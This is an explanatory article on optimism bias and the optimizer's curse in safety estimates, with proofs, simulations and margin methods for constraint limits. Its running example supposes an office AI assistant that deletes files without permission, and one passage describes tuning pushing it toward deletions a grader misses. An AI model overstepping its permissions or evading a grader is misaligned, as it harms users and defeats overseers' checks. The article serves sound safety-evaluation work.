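# Why optimized policies look safer on their own training samples than they really are

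## Measuring a policy's safety on the samples that shaped it

A policy, in machine learning and decision theory, is any rule that turns situations into actions. A thermostat follows one, and a language model with fixed weights and settings is one too. Developers usually tune a policy on a finite set of recorded or simulated situations, and they often use the same set to estimate how much harm it will do. That estimate tends to be too low. This can happen even when every harm is counted correctly, because tuning favours policies whose harms happened to be rare in that particular set. According to *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021), machine-learning researchers call this error in-sample bias and optimization researchers call it the optimizer's curse. Optimism bias is the average amount by which the estimate falls below the tuned policy's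 true rate of harm.

### Reward, cost and limit

Take an office assistant built on a language model. It files documents and answers mail, and now and then it deletes a file it had no permission to delete. Its *reward* is a score for the useful work. Its *constraint cost* is its expected rate of harm, here the share of runs with a forbidden deletion, and the *limit* is the highest constraint cost its developers will accept. Let the limit be 4%. (A real one would surely be stricter, but 4% keeps the arithmetic readable.)

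The developers could instead subtract points for each deletion and watch a single score. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), explains the trouble with that: an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere. A separate constraint keeps "what we want" apart from "what must not happen." The usual formal frame is the constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which actions earn rewards and also run up costs. In the notation of *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy is feasible if

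E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where τ is one complete run under the policy, C(τ) is the cost of that run and κ is the limit. The E stands for an average over all the runs the policy could produce, and nobody ever observes that average. Developers have a *sample*, some finite number of runs, and they average over those.

An *in-sample estimate* is the average cost over samples that helped to shape the policy, while a *held-out estimate* is the average over samples that had no influence on it. The two are calculated the same way and differ only in how the samples were used beforehand. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that when searching over prompts, an item that has helped to pick the winner "no longer serves only as a measuring device." They distinguish the question of which candidate looked best on the search sample from that of how well the output of the whole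 tuning procedure will do on fresh data. Without a search, the two questions have the same answer.

Even a held-out estimate varies from one sample to the next, and its *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For pass/fail runs, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the violation rate and n is the number of runs. For an assistant that commits violations in 5% of runs, the standard error over 400 runs is √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 1.09 percentage points. An *upper confidence bound* is a number calculated from the data that lies above the true violation rate with a stated probability. If the 400 runs show a 5% rate, adding 1.645 standard errors gives a 95% bound of about 6.8%. The 95% applies to a policy that the developers chose before seeing the runs.

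### How samples get into a policy

Gradient training repeatedly uses the samples to calculate how a small change in each of the model's weights would alter its performance, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. These adjustments fit the model to accidental features of the samples as well as general ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes training directly on the test set as the extreme case of adapting to it, and tuning a model's settings on it as a milder form. The samples can also shape a policy indirectly, through a model fitted to them that predicts how well each policy would do. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that an optimizer can exploit such a model's errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

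A sample can determine which policy people use without changing any weights, if it is used to choose among finished candidates. These may be prompts, separately trained models, or checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates a developer who privately enters many variants in a public chatbot ranking and publishes only the best. With twenty variants, the top score was about 50 points higher than with a single entry. Some of that gain can be real, since the top-scoring variant may also be a better one. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, separated real improvement from luck in a search for prompts that detect toxic comments. They scored each prompt by its accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst. The best of 36 prompts beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points. If none of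 the 36 had been better than the starting prompt, the best of them would still have shown an average gain of 2.7 points.

Setting a threshold is also a choice among policies, though it looks more harmless because it involves only one number. Suppose a monitor gives each of the assistant's actions a risk score and blocks those above a cutoff, and the developers lower the cutoff until the violation rate on their sample drops to 4%. Each cutoff gives a different policy, and the developers have chosen one by its violation rate on that sample. Marchenko and Somov also treat threshold changes as policy choices. Eleven of their 36 prompts were one-line edits that mainly changed how readily the model answers "yes", and they pooled these with the prompts that optimizers had written.

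### Twenty assistants and a limit of 4%

Now suppose the developers have twenty versions of the assistant that differ only in ways that don't affect safety. Each version makes a forbidden deletion in 5% of runs, so all twenty are over the limit, but the developers don't know this. They test each version on its own 400 runs and choose the one with the lowest measured violation rate.

The twenty estimates scatter around 5% with a standard error of 1.09 points. On average, the smallest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve lies 1.87 standard deviations below the centre, a figure that follows from the constants in Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. The lowest estimate should therefore average

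5 − 1.87 × 1.09 ≈ 3%

which is about 12 violations in 400 runs, where the true rate would lead one to expect 20. Against a limit of 4% the chosen version appears safe with a point to spare. The developers then run it on 400 new tasks, and the result is about 5%.

The assistant did not change between the two tests, and each of the twenty estimates was unbiased. If the developers had tested version 7 repeatedly, 400 runs at a time, the results would have averaged its true rate of 5%. But under their rule, they report version 7's figure only when it is the lowest of the twenty, and in those cases it averages about 3%. This selection caused the error. The optimizer's curse theorem shows that selecting by unbiased estimates cannot, on average, make the chosen version look less safe than it is.

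A single version would measure below the 4% limit about one time in five. At least one of the twenty does so about 99 times in 100, so this procedure approves an unacceptable assistant almost every time. The ordinary upper confidence bound is also too low. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the 3% estimate gives about 4.4%, which is still below the true rate. A bound that accounts for choosing among twenty versions has to be higher.

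The shortfall grows slowly with the number of candidates. On the same bell-curve approximation, the lowest estimate averages 4.4% with two versions, 3.7% with five and 2.5% with fifty. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so the developers would need 1,600 runs per version to halve the shortfall.

The bias shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculate the expected disappointment when choosing among three options whose estimates each have a standard error of one. It is 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one unit apart, and 0.07 when they are three units apart. (Their original paper gave the middle figure as 0.22, so the bias shrinks more slowly than they first reported.) Once one option is clearly better, luck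 rarely decides which one wins, but it often does when the options are nearly tied. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. High scores are good here, so the bias is upward. The winner's score averaged 51.51%, but its true success rate averaged 50.28%. The worse model won in 43.4% of the draws.

Picking the version with the lowest estimate may still be a reasonable decision, even though the naive estimate is too optimistic, as the statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* points out. This holds when the estimates are about equally noisy. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* simulates a trader who picks the best-looking moment to sell from forecasts that get noisier the further ahead they reach. Past a certain point, considering more forecasts led to worse sales, eventually worse than selling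 at random, because the trader kept choosing moments that looked good only because of noise. In the office example, the same mistake would be to test some assistants on 400 runs and others on 40, then pick the one with the lowest rate.

### When all the versions face the same runs

Suppose all twenty versions run the same 400 tasks, instead of each having its own 400 runs. The error in each estimate then has a part that the versions share and a part of its own. If the tasks happen to include few folders with confusing permissions, every version looks safer by a similar amount. This shared error doesn't change which estimate is lowest, so only the separate parts affect the selection. If the correlation between any two versions' errors is 0.75, the separate part has a standard error of 1.09 × √(1 − 0.75), or about 0.55 points, and the lowest estimate averages about 4% instead of 3%. Perfect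 correlation would remove the bias, because the errors would have no separate part.

But the winner's figure still includes the part of the error that all twenty versions share. Each estimate still has a standard error of 1.09 points, so an easy batch of tasks will make them all look safer than they are.

How often two policies err together has to be measured. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Viakhirev and colleagues measured how sharing questions affects the winner's score, using eight configurations of one language model and a budget of 64 exam questions. The winner's score overstated the best true accuracy by an average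 of 3.09 points when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.87 points when each answered its own eight. Sharing doesn't account for all of that difference, since having eight questions instead of 64 by itself multiplies the standard error by about 2.8.

Using the same tasks may help less for rare harms. In Miller's derivation, the benefit comes from different models tending to find the same questions hard, and randomness in each model's answers adds nothing to it. Shared tasks therefore help a lot if the assistant deletes files because certain folders confuse it, but if it deletes them more or less at random, the twenty versions' errors stay nearly independent even on identical tasks.

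### Other ways for a safety figure to be wrong

A safety figure can also mislead for reasons that have nothing to do with choosing, and the remedies differ.

Sampling noise affects even a policy that nobody selected. One version, fixed in advance and tested on 400 runs, will show a rate between about 2.9% and 7.1% in 95% of such tests. These errors fall on both sides of the true rate and average out over repeated tests, whereas optimism bias has the same sign each time developers test twenty versions and choose one. The fresh test of the winner is also noisy. About one time in five it will show 4% or less, and the developers will believe they have confirmed their result.

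Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the test and those in use. If the developers draw their tasks from tidy folders and customers have messy ones, the true rate in use might be 8%, while a fresh test on tidy folders would still show 5%. Shift and optimism bias are easy to confuse because both make a good figure get worse on new data. Recht and colleagues had to separate the two when they rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had been tuning against for almost ten years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 images. They split the fall into an adaptivity gap (optimism bias, in the terms used here), a distribution gap and random sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error could account for about one point. If years of tuning had caused the rest,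 the later and more heavily tuned models should have lost the most, but the models with the highest original scores lost less. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. That is good evidence about ImageNet, where the old test set held 50,000 images and the standard error was around a fifth of a point, but weak evidence about a choice among twenty policies on 400 runs each.

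New samples do less to expose a faulty measure of harm than any other error. Suppose the automatic grader notices only half of the forbidden deletions. A true rate of 10% will then be measured as 5% on the old runs and on any number of new ones. Xu and colleagues state the same limit for their leaderboard correction. It deals with luck in the sampling of tasks, but what anyone can conclude about real use from the corrected score still depends on how representative the tasks are and on what the score means. Tuning can make a faulty measure worse. If it pushes the assistant toward the kind of deletion that the grader misses, the measured rate will fall on both old and new runs even though the assistant keeps making forbidden deletions.

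## Proofs that the estimated cost comes out too low

The example of the twenty assistants illustrates a general fact about minimization that has a short proof. The proof is simplest for the *objective*, the quantity the optimizer minimizes. A limit on harm is usually a constraint rather than the objective, so it needs a separate argument.

### The lowest average on a sample

Suppose developers want the policy with the lowest expected cost but can observe only n sampled situations. They replace the expectation with an average over the sample and minimize that, a method that operations researchers call *sample average approximation*. Let f(x, ξ) be the cost of policy x in situation ξ. The true optimum V and the sampled optimum Vₙ are

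V = minimum over x of E[f(x, ξ)]

Vₙ = minimum over x of (1/n) Σ f(x, ξᵢ)

Mak, Morton and Wood proved that E[Vₙ] ≤ V in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (1999). Vₙ is the lowest average cost that any policy achieves on the sample, so on every sample it is at most the average cost of any fixed policy x. The expected value of x's average cost is its true cost, so E[Vₙ] is at most the true cost of x. This holds for every x, including the best policy, whose true cost is V.

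The proof makes very few assumptions about the problem. Each fixed policy's average cost over the sample must be an unbiased estimate of its true cost, but the cost can jump as the policy changes, and the situations need not be independent draws. Mak and colleagues attribute the shortfall to "inside information", because the optimizer only has to hedge against what is in the sample rather than against everything that might happen, as a good policy must.

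For example, if policy A costs 0 on heads and 10 on tails, and policy B costs the reverse, both have a true cost of 5 with a fair coin. After one toss, one of them has an average cost of 0, so V₁ is always 0. The sampled optimum averages 2.5 after two or three tosses, 3.1 after four and 4.6 after a hundred.

Mak and colleagues also proved that this average never falls as the sample grows, so E[Vₙ] ≤ E[Vₙ₊₁]. (They credit Norkin, Pflug and Ruszczyński with an independent proof.) Leaving out each of n + 1 situations in turn gives n + 1 samples of size n. Any policy's average cost on the full sample equals the mean of its averages on these smaller samples. The optimizer must use a single policy for the full sample, and choosing a separate policy for each smaller sample would give a mean cost at least as low. Vₙ₊₁ is therefore at least the mean of the n + 1 smaller optima. Each of those optima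 has expectation E[Vₙ], so E[Vₙ₊₁] is at least E[Vₙ].

The bias can shrink more slowly when several policies are tied for best. Linderoth, Shapiro and Wright (2002) explain this in *The Empirical Behavior of Sampling Methods for Stochastic Programming* with a large-sample approximation. Each policy's error roughly follows a bell curve whose width shrinks as 1/√n, and the error in Vₙ is roughly the lowest error among the policies that are truly optimal. If only one policy is optimal, its error averages zero, so the bias shrinks faster than 1/√n. If several are optimal, the lowest of their errors averages below zero, so the bias can shrink as slowly as 1/√n.

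With the fair coin, the shortfall shrinks slowly, from 0.40 at 100 tosses to 0.04 at 10,000. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, policy A is clearly better (an expected cost of 4 against 6), and the shortfall is already below 0.01 at 100 tosses. In a finite sample, near ties behave much like exact ties. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) reports that in many numerical experiments the bias fell slowly and could still be significant with large samples. The bias should also fall slowly in a search over prompts that all work about equally well.

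### Measuring the distance from the best policy

Mak and colleagues wanted to use the inequality to put an upper limit on the *optimality gap* of a policy found by any method. The gap is the policy's true cost minus V. V is unknown, but Vₙ lies below it on average. The policy's average cost on a sample, minus Vₙ on the same sample, therefore overstates the gap on average, which is the safe direction of error for an upper limit.

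They draw 30 independent batches of situations, none of them used to find the candidate, and solve the sampled problem on each batch. Subtracting each batch's optimal cost from the candidate's average cost on the same batch gives 30 differences with mean D and standard deviation s. The approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 0 to D + 1.70 × s/√30, where 1.70 comes from Student's t distribution. They compare this with a cruder version that estimates the candidate's cost and the sampled optimum on separate samples.

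They tried both on four planning problems: allocating vehicles (DB1), expanding an electric power system (WRPM1), positioning a trucking fleet (20TERM) and adding capacity to a telecommunications network (SSN). The two cost columns below come from the separate-sample version.

| Problem | Situations per batch | Average sampled optimum | Candidate's cost on new samples | 95% interval for the gap, separate samples | 95% interval for the gap, same samples |
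|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB1 | 25 | −17,548 | −17,661 | 0 to 328 | 0 to 28 |
| WRPM1 | 25 | 288,865 | 289,204 | 0 to 1,329 | 0 to 243 |
| 20TERM | 25 | 253,446 | 254,425 | 0 to 2,616 | 0 to 187 |
| SSN | 1,000 | 9.22 | 9.98 | 0 to 1.09 | 0 to 0.77 |

Using the same samples for both costs cancels much of the noise. To get equally narrow intervals with separate samples, Mak and colleagues would have needed roughly 17 times as many samples for SSN and 4,100 times as many for DB1. In three of the problems, the same-sample interval is at most 0.2% of the candidate's cost, even though each batch held only 25 situations out of millions or more. DB1's candidate cost 113 less on new samples than the average sampled optimum, but this is not evidence against the theorem, because the two figures have error margins of 139 and 189.

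SSN is the hardest of the four problems and the most like a safety problem. As Linderoth and colleagues describe it, the planner adds capacity to minimize the expected rate of unmet requests under about 10⁷⁰ possible patterns of demand. Thirty plans, each optimized on 1,000 patterns, left an average of 9.22 requests unmet on those patterns. The candidate plan, an average of those thirty, left 9.98 unmet on 100,000 new patterns. In a problem of this form, an averaged plan leaves no more requests unmet than the plans in it do on average. The estimates for the thirty plans were therefore too low by an average of about 0.76 or more, give or take sampling error, which is nearly 8% of the 9.98 measured on new patterns.

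Solving thirty optimization problems to check one policy takes a lot of computation. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2005) showed that a single batch can be enough when it is large, and gave an example in which a small batch fails. In the example, the decision is a number between −1 and 1, and its cost is that number times a random quantity with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The best decision is therefore −1 and the worst is 1. In about 24% of samples of 50, the average of the random quantity is negative, so the worst decision has the lowest cost on the sample. If that decision is also the candidate being checked, the estimated gap and the width of its confidence interval are both zero in those samples. A nominal 90% interval then covers the true gap at most 76% of the time.

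A policy's estimated cost can be inaccurate even when its optimality gap is small. The twenty assistants all have the same true deletion rate, so the gap is zero whichever one the developers pick. But the estimate for the lowest-scoring one is still about two points too low.

### The error in the winner's own estimate

Mak and colleagues compare the winning estimate with the true cost of the best policy. For a sign-off, the relevant comparison is with the true cost of the policy the developers actually chose. Smith and Winkler proved the result for this comparison in 2006, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes one line. They write about values, where high is good. For costs, let s be the option with the lowest estimate and b the truly best option, and put a hat on each estimate. Then

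Ĉₛ − Cₛ ≤ Ĉₛ − C_b ≤ Ĉ_b − C_b

The left inequality holds because b has the lowest true cost, and the right one because s has the lowest estimate. The last term is the error for one fixed option, so it averages zero when the estimates are unbiased. On average, the chosen option's estimate is therefore too low or, at best, correct.

The middle term is the comparison that Mak and colleagues make. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, point out that the two errors differ by exactly the *regret*, the loss from having chosen something other than the best option. In Xu and colleagues' simulation of two nearly tied models, the winner's average score was 1.23 points above its own true rate and 1.01 points above the better model's. The difference of 0.22 points is the regret, which comes from the draws in which the worse model won. An estimate corrected only to match the best available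 policy would still make the chosen policy look better than it is by the amount of the regret.

Smith and Winkler's examples use independent bell-curve estimates. When the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The figures that needed correcting were those for options of unequal value. They came from a faulty simulation, and Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed the error:

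| Distance between neighbouring true values, in standard errors | Expected disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected figure | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

A rough calculation shows that the printed figures couldn't have been right. Spreading the three options symmetrically can't lower the average winning estimate, which therefore stays at 0.85 or more. At a distance of 0.2, the best option is worth 0.2 and wins 42% of the time, so the winner's true value averages at most 0.08. The disappointment must be at least 0.77, but the paper had 0.66. The correction matters for anyone who hopes that a clear favourite makes the bias negligible. At a distance of two standard errors, the best option wins 92 times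 in 100, and its estimate is still inflated by a fifth of a standard error on average, four times what the original paper reported. (The remedy they propose is Bayesian, mixing each estimate with a prior one.)

Both theorems assume that the estimate for each fixed policy is unbiased. This holds for a violation rate but can fail for a measure of the worst outcomes. Suppose each run does damage of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and harm is measured as the average damage in the worst half of runs. The true value is 1. In a sample of two runs, the worst half is the worse run, which shows no damage a quarter of the time, so the estimate averages 0.75 even without any selection among policies. *Assessing solution quality in risk-averse stochastic programs* (van Beesten, Koning and Morton, 2024) traces this bias to a hidden optimization. Computing a tail average involves finding the best cutoff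 for the tail, and when the cutoff comes from the same sample, the argument of Mak and colleagues applies to it. Selecting among policies can then add further error.

### Derivation: the error in a constraint

Suppose the developers want the assistant that does the most useful work among those with a deletion rate of at most 4%. The version they choose generally doesn't have the lowest estimated deletion rate, so neither theorem applies to that estimate. They could instead subtract a penalty for deletions from the reward and maximize the resulting score. Smith and Winkler's theorem would then imply that the winner's estimated score is too high on average, but the reward estimate might account for all of the excess.

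The expected error in the cost can be derived directly. Let there be m policies, where policy i has true cost Cᵢ and an estimate Ĉᵢ that is unbiased, so E[Ĉᵢ] = Cᵢ. (The number m is finite even for neural networks, since computers store weights with finite precision.) Let Sᵢ be 1 if the developers select policy i and 0 if they don't. The error in the selected policy's estimate is

Σ Sᵢ(Ĉᵢ − Cᵢ)

because every term except one is zero. Now take expectations. Since Ĉᵢ − Cᵢ averages zero, the expectation of Sᵢ(Ĉᵢ − Cᵢ) is by definition the covariance of Sᵢ and Ĉᵢ. Therefore

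expected error = Σ Cov(Sᵢ, Ĉᵢ)

A covariance is negative when one quantity tends to be high while the other is low. Each covariance here also equals the probability that the developers select policy i times the average error in its estimate when they do. For the twenty assistants, each product is 1/20 × (−2) points, and the twenty products add up to −2 points. The identity holds for any selection rule, whether or not the policies share samples. If the rule sometimes selects nothing, the sum is the average error among the actual selections times the probability that a policy is selected.

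### When the error is downward

The covariance for a policy is negative or zero if a lower cost estimate makes the policy more likely to be selected. Penalizing the estimated cost has this effect when the developers know the rewards exactly. Maximizing Rᵢ − λĈᵢ, where Rᵢ is the reward and λ the size of the penalty, is the same as minimizing Ĉᵢ − Rᵢ/λ. Smith and Winkler's theorem applies to that minimization, and because the rewards are exact, all the error comes from the cost estimates. The argument also works with noisy rewards if their errors are independent of the errors in the costs.

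Even when developers test only one policy, the cost they report is too low on average if they would have withheld a bad result. Suppose an assistant has a true deletion rate of 5%, and its developers test it on 400 runs and report the result only if the measured rate is 4% or lower. The assistant passes about one time in five, and when it does, the measured rate averages about 3.6%. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks 2013) describes the corresponding bias in estimates of value, where people overvalue any prospect they accept because its estimate exceeds a threshold. Marks considers this more general than the optimizer's curse.

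When developers filter several versions of an assistant and take the passing one with the highest known reward, its estimated cost is also too low on average if each version has its own test runs. This is because a low estimate helps a version pass without affecting whether the others pass. If the versions share runs, the estimate can be too low or too high on average. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the developers prefer version A but fall back on version B if A fails. A's true rate is 5%, but it measures 4% on an easy batch of runs and 6% on a hard one. B's true rate is 2%, but it measures 0% on an easy batch and 4% on a hard one. On easy batches the developers choose A, with an estimate one point too low. On hard batches they choose B, with an estimate two points too high. If the two kinds of batch are equally common, the estimate is half a point too high on average, because B's estimate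 is low only on the batches where A passes and is chosen instead.

### When it vanishes or reverses

If the choice is independent of the cost estimates, every covariance is zero. Developers who choose an assistant by its reward on one set of runs, then measure deletions on another set, get an unbiased estimate of its deletion rate. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) shows that the choice and the estimates can sometimes be independent even when they come from the same data. An analyst who picks the biological marker with the largest sample variance gets an unbiased estimate of its mean if the measurements follow a bell curve, because the sample mean and sample variance are then independent. This doesn't hold for pass/fail data, where the violation rate determines the variance.

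Leaving cost out of the selection rule is therefore not enough, since the estimated cost may still be related to whatever the developers do select on. Russo and Zou also prove that the average error, in either direction, is at most σ√(2I). Here σ is the standard error of each estimate (using a bell-curve approximation), and I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. With twenty policies, I is at most the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. For the assistants, this limits the average error to 2.7 points, and the actual shortfall is about 2.

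To see a reversal, take two assistants that each have a true reward of 10 and a true deletion rate of 5%, and test them on separate batches of tasks. Half of all batches are busy. They give the assistant more useful work to do and also more files to delete by mistake, so it measures a reward of 12 and a deletion rate of 6%. On a quiet batch it measures 8 and 4%. The developers pick the higher reward and toss a coin if there is a tie. At least one of the two assistants gets a busy batch three times in four, and when that happens an assistant with a busy batch wins. The winner's deletion rate therefore averages

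0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5%

which is half a point too high. In the identity, each assistant contributes a covariance of +0.25.

A small penalty doesn't change this. If the developers subtract one point of reward for each percentage point of deletions, a busy batch scores 6 and a quiet one 4, so the busy batch still wins. If they subtract three points instead, the scores are −6 and −4, so the quiet batch wins and the reported rate averages 4.5%. A limit on the measured deletion rate can have the same effect. A 7% limit excludes nothing, and the reported rate stays at 5.5%. A 5% limit is an *active constraint*, meaning that it restricts the optimizer's choice, and only an assistant with a quiet batch can pass. Every assistant the developers approve then has a measured deletion rate of 4%, one point below its true rate.

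## How often a limit met on the samples is broken in truth

In the case statisticians understand best, where a policy's parameters can be adjusted continuously, a policy that is exactly at its limit on the samples is really over it about half the time. Collecting more data barely changes that. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) proves this. The average error in an estimate doesn't reveal how often the limit is broken.

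### One adjustable cutoff

The monitor in the office example blocks any action whose risk score is above a cutoff. A higher cutoff lets the assistant do more work but also lets more forbidden deletions through. The developers set a limit of 5% on the share of runs that contain a forbidden deletion. They record 400 runs and choose the highest cutoff at which no more than 20 contain one.

Some cutoff has a true violation rate of exactly 5%. The developers end up above it, and therefore over the limit, whenever that cutoff would have produced 20 violations or fewer on their sample. Since it produces 20 on average, this happens a little more than half the time. The binomial distribution gives the exact figures:

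| Recorded runs | Chance that the true rate is over 5% | Average true rate | Average excess when it is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 56% | 5.24% | 1.0 points |
| 4,000 | 52% | 5.02% | 0.29 points |
| 40,000 | 51% | 5.00% | 0.09 points |

With a hundred times as many runs, breaches are almost as frequent, but the typical breach is about a tenth of the size. Most breaches come from ordinary sampling noise, which matters because the optimizer leaves no margin below the limit. Optimism bias contributes very little. It is 0.24 points at 400 runs and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the size of the typical breach.

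Xue and colleagues prove the general version. Let κ be the limit, C the true cost of the tuned policy and n the number of samples. For large n,

√n (C − κ) approximately follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the cost of a single run under the best policy that truly meets the limit. Half of a bell curve centred on zero lies above zero, so the true cost is over the limit half the time.

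The optimizer pushes the tuned policy's estimated cost to the limit, so its true cost differs from the limit only by the estimate's sampling error. As the sample grows, the tuned policy approaches the best policy that truly meets the limit, and its sampling error becomes nearly the same as that fixed policy's. A fixed policy's error is as likely to be positive as negative, so the tuned policy's true cost is about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

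The theorem requires that the loss and the cost change smoothly with the parameters, that there is a single best policy, and that the loss curves upward around it in the directions that the constraint leaves open. The constraint must also raise the lowest achievable loss. If the best policy would stay below the limit even without a constraint, the chance of a breach goes to zero as the sample grows.

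Xue and colleagues checked the result on census records, training a classifier to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A fairness constraint required the share of men labelled as high earners to differ from the share of women by no more than a set tolerance, between 1 and 5 percentage points. They treated the full dataset as the population, which let them calculate the true gap, and drew 100 training sets from it. Classifiers that met the tolerance on their training data broke it in the population about half the time.

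### Several limits at once

A real system usually has more than one limit. An assistant might have separate limits on deleting files, leaking private data and sending mail without permission. If ten limits are all active and their sampling errors are independent, the chance that the tuned policy truly meets all of them is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

If the errors tend to move together, assuming independence understates the chance of meeting every limit. When every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of meeting all ten limits is 1 in 11. This is because each error can be written as one of ten independent noise terms minus a shared eleventh, so all ten errors are negative only if the shared term is the largest of the eleven. With perfect correlation, the chance would be one half, the same as for a single limit. Inactive limits hardly affect this calculation in a large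 sample, so ten limits with two active behave roughly like two limits.

### Choosing among separate candidates

The twenty assistants, with a true rate of 5% against a limit of 4%, did much worse than a coin toss, since at least one of them passed almost every time. Neighbouring cutoffs differ on only a few runs, so their estimates have nearly the same errors and the optimizer gains little by moving between them. Separately tested assistants have separate errors, and the developers pick the luckiest. With K similar candidates, the bias is of order

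σ √(2 ln K / n)

This is Russo and Zou's upper bound when the mutual information takes its maximum value, ln K, and it becomes accurate for large K. The bias therefore shrinks only as fast as the sampling noise, whereas the bias for the cutoff shrank much faster.

More runs do eventually solve the developers' problem here, though. At 10,000 runs per version, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so a version with a true rate of 5% will almost never have a measured rate of 4%. Luedtke and Ahmed (2008) prove in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints* that with finitely many candidates, the chance of picking anything but the best acceptable one falls exponentially as the sample grows, provided that the best one's true rate is strictly below the limit. Finitely many candidates always leave a gap between the limit and the nearest candidate above it,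 so a large enough sample is sufficient to distinguish the two. An adjustable cutoff leaves no such gap, because there is always a setting with a true rate just over the limit.

### A margin of standard errors

The developers can protect themselves by demanding a lower rate on the sample than they will accept in truth. If the measured rate is p, they can require

p + 1.645 √(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ 5%

With 2,500 runs, this means a measured rate of about 4.3%, or at most 108 violations instead of 125. The measured rate would need to be about 3.5% with 400 runs and about 4.65% with 10,000. Xue and colleagues show that a margin of this kind brings the chance of a breach to 5% in large samples, for policies that satisfy the conditions of their theorem. The adjustable cutoff comes close to this: at 2,500 runs, its true rate is over the limit about 6% of the time. The excess arises because samples with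 few violations also give a small standard error, so the margin is thinnest when the sample most understates the true rate.

Each limit needs a wider margin when a policy must meet ten limits instead of one. If each limit has a 95% chance of holding and the errors are independent, all ten hold about 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of meeting all ten, the developers must raise the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 to 2.57, which lowers the acceptable measured rate at 2,500 runs to about 4%.

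An older margin covers the largest underestimate among all the policies the optimizer could have chosen. It remains valid however the optimizer chooses, but it is usually much too cautious because it is the same size for a policy with steady costs as for one with erratic costs. The standard-error margin adapts to each policy, but it depends on the tuned policy settling near one particular policy.

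The twenty assistants don't converge, and the margin is too small for them. With a limit of 4% and 400 runs, the margin allows at most ten violations. A single version with a true violation rate of 5% would pass less than 1% of the time, but if all twenty had that rate, at least one would pass about 17% of the time. If their true rates were just above 4%, at least one would pass nearly 80% of the time.

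### The same margin by reweighting the runs

The standard-error margin is awkward to use in training because it generally makes a convex constraint non-convex, so a mixture of two acceptable policies may no longer be acceptable. Xue and colleagues replace this constraint with a *distributionally robust* one, which must hold for every distribution of situations within a certain distance of the sample. They let an imagined adversary put more weight on the costly runs and require the weighted average cost to stay below the limit.

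They restrict the adversary by the chi-squared divergence, which here is the average squared change in the weights, taking each run's original weight as 1. If that average may be at most z²/n, the adversary can raise the average cost by exactly

z σ̂ / √n

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the costs in the sample. (This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as long as no weight has to become negative.) The result is the standard-error margin again. In the example with 2,500 runs and 108 violations, the worst reweighting counts each violating run as about 1.15 runs and each clean run as about 0.99. The violation rate rises from 4.3% to just under 5%.

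This form doesn't require a separate variance estimate, and it works with ordinary stochastic training methods. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy under a penalty for cost and raising the penalty if the reweighted cost is still over the limit. Because a count of violations jumps as the parameters change, its gradients would be useless, so Xue and colleagues use a smooth substitute to adjust the policy and the true count to adjust the penalty. When they don't know which limits are active, they first train without margins, see which limits the policy reaches, and then retrain with margins on only those. This identifies the right limits with near certainty in large samples, though a small sample could miss one.

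The first test of the method used a simulated shop that stocks four items, with a limit on unmet demand for each of two pairs of items. Over 1,000 repetitions with samples of 30, 300 and 3,000, how often both limits held approached the theoretical value as the samples grew. On the census data, the classifiers met the fairness tolerance at close to the target rates of 60, 75, 90 and 95%. Going from no margin to the 95% target raised the error rate by about 2 percentage points. The results were similar with a different fairness measure and with data on credit-card defaults.

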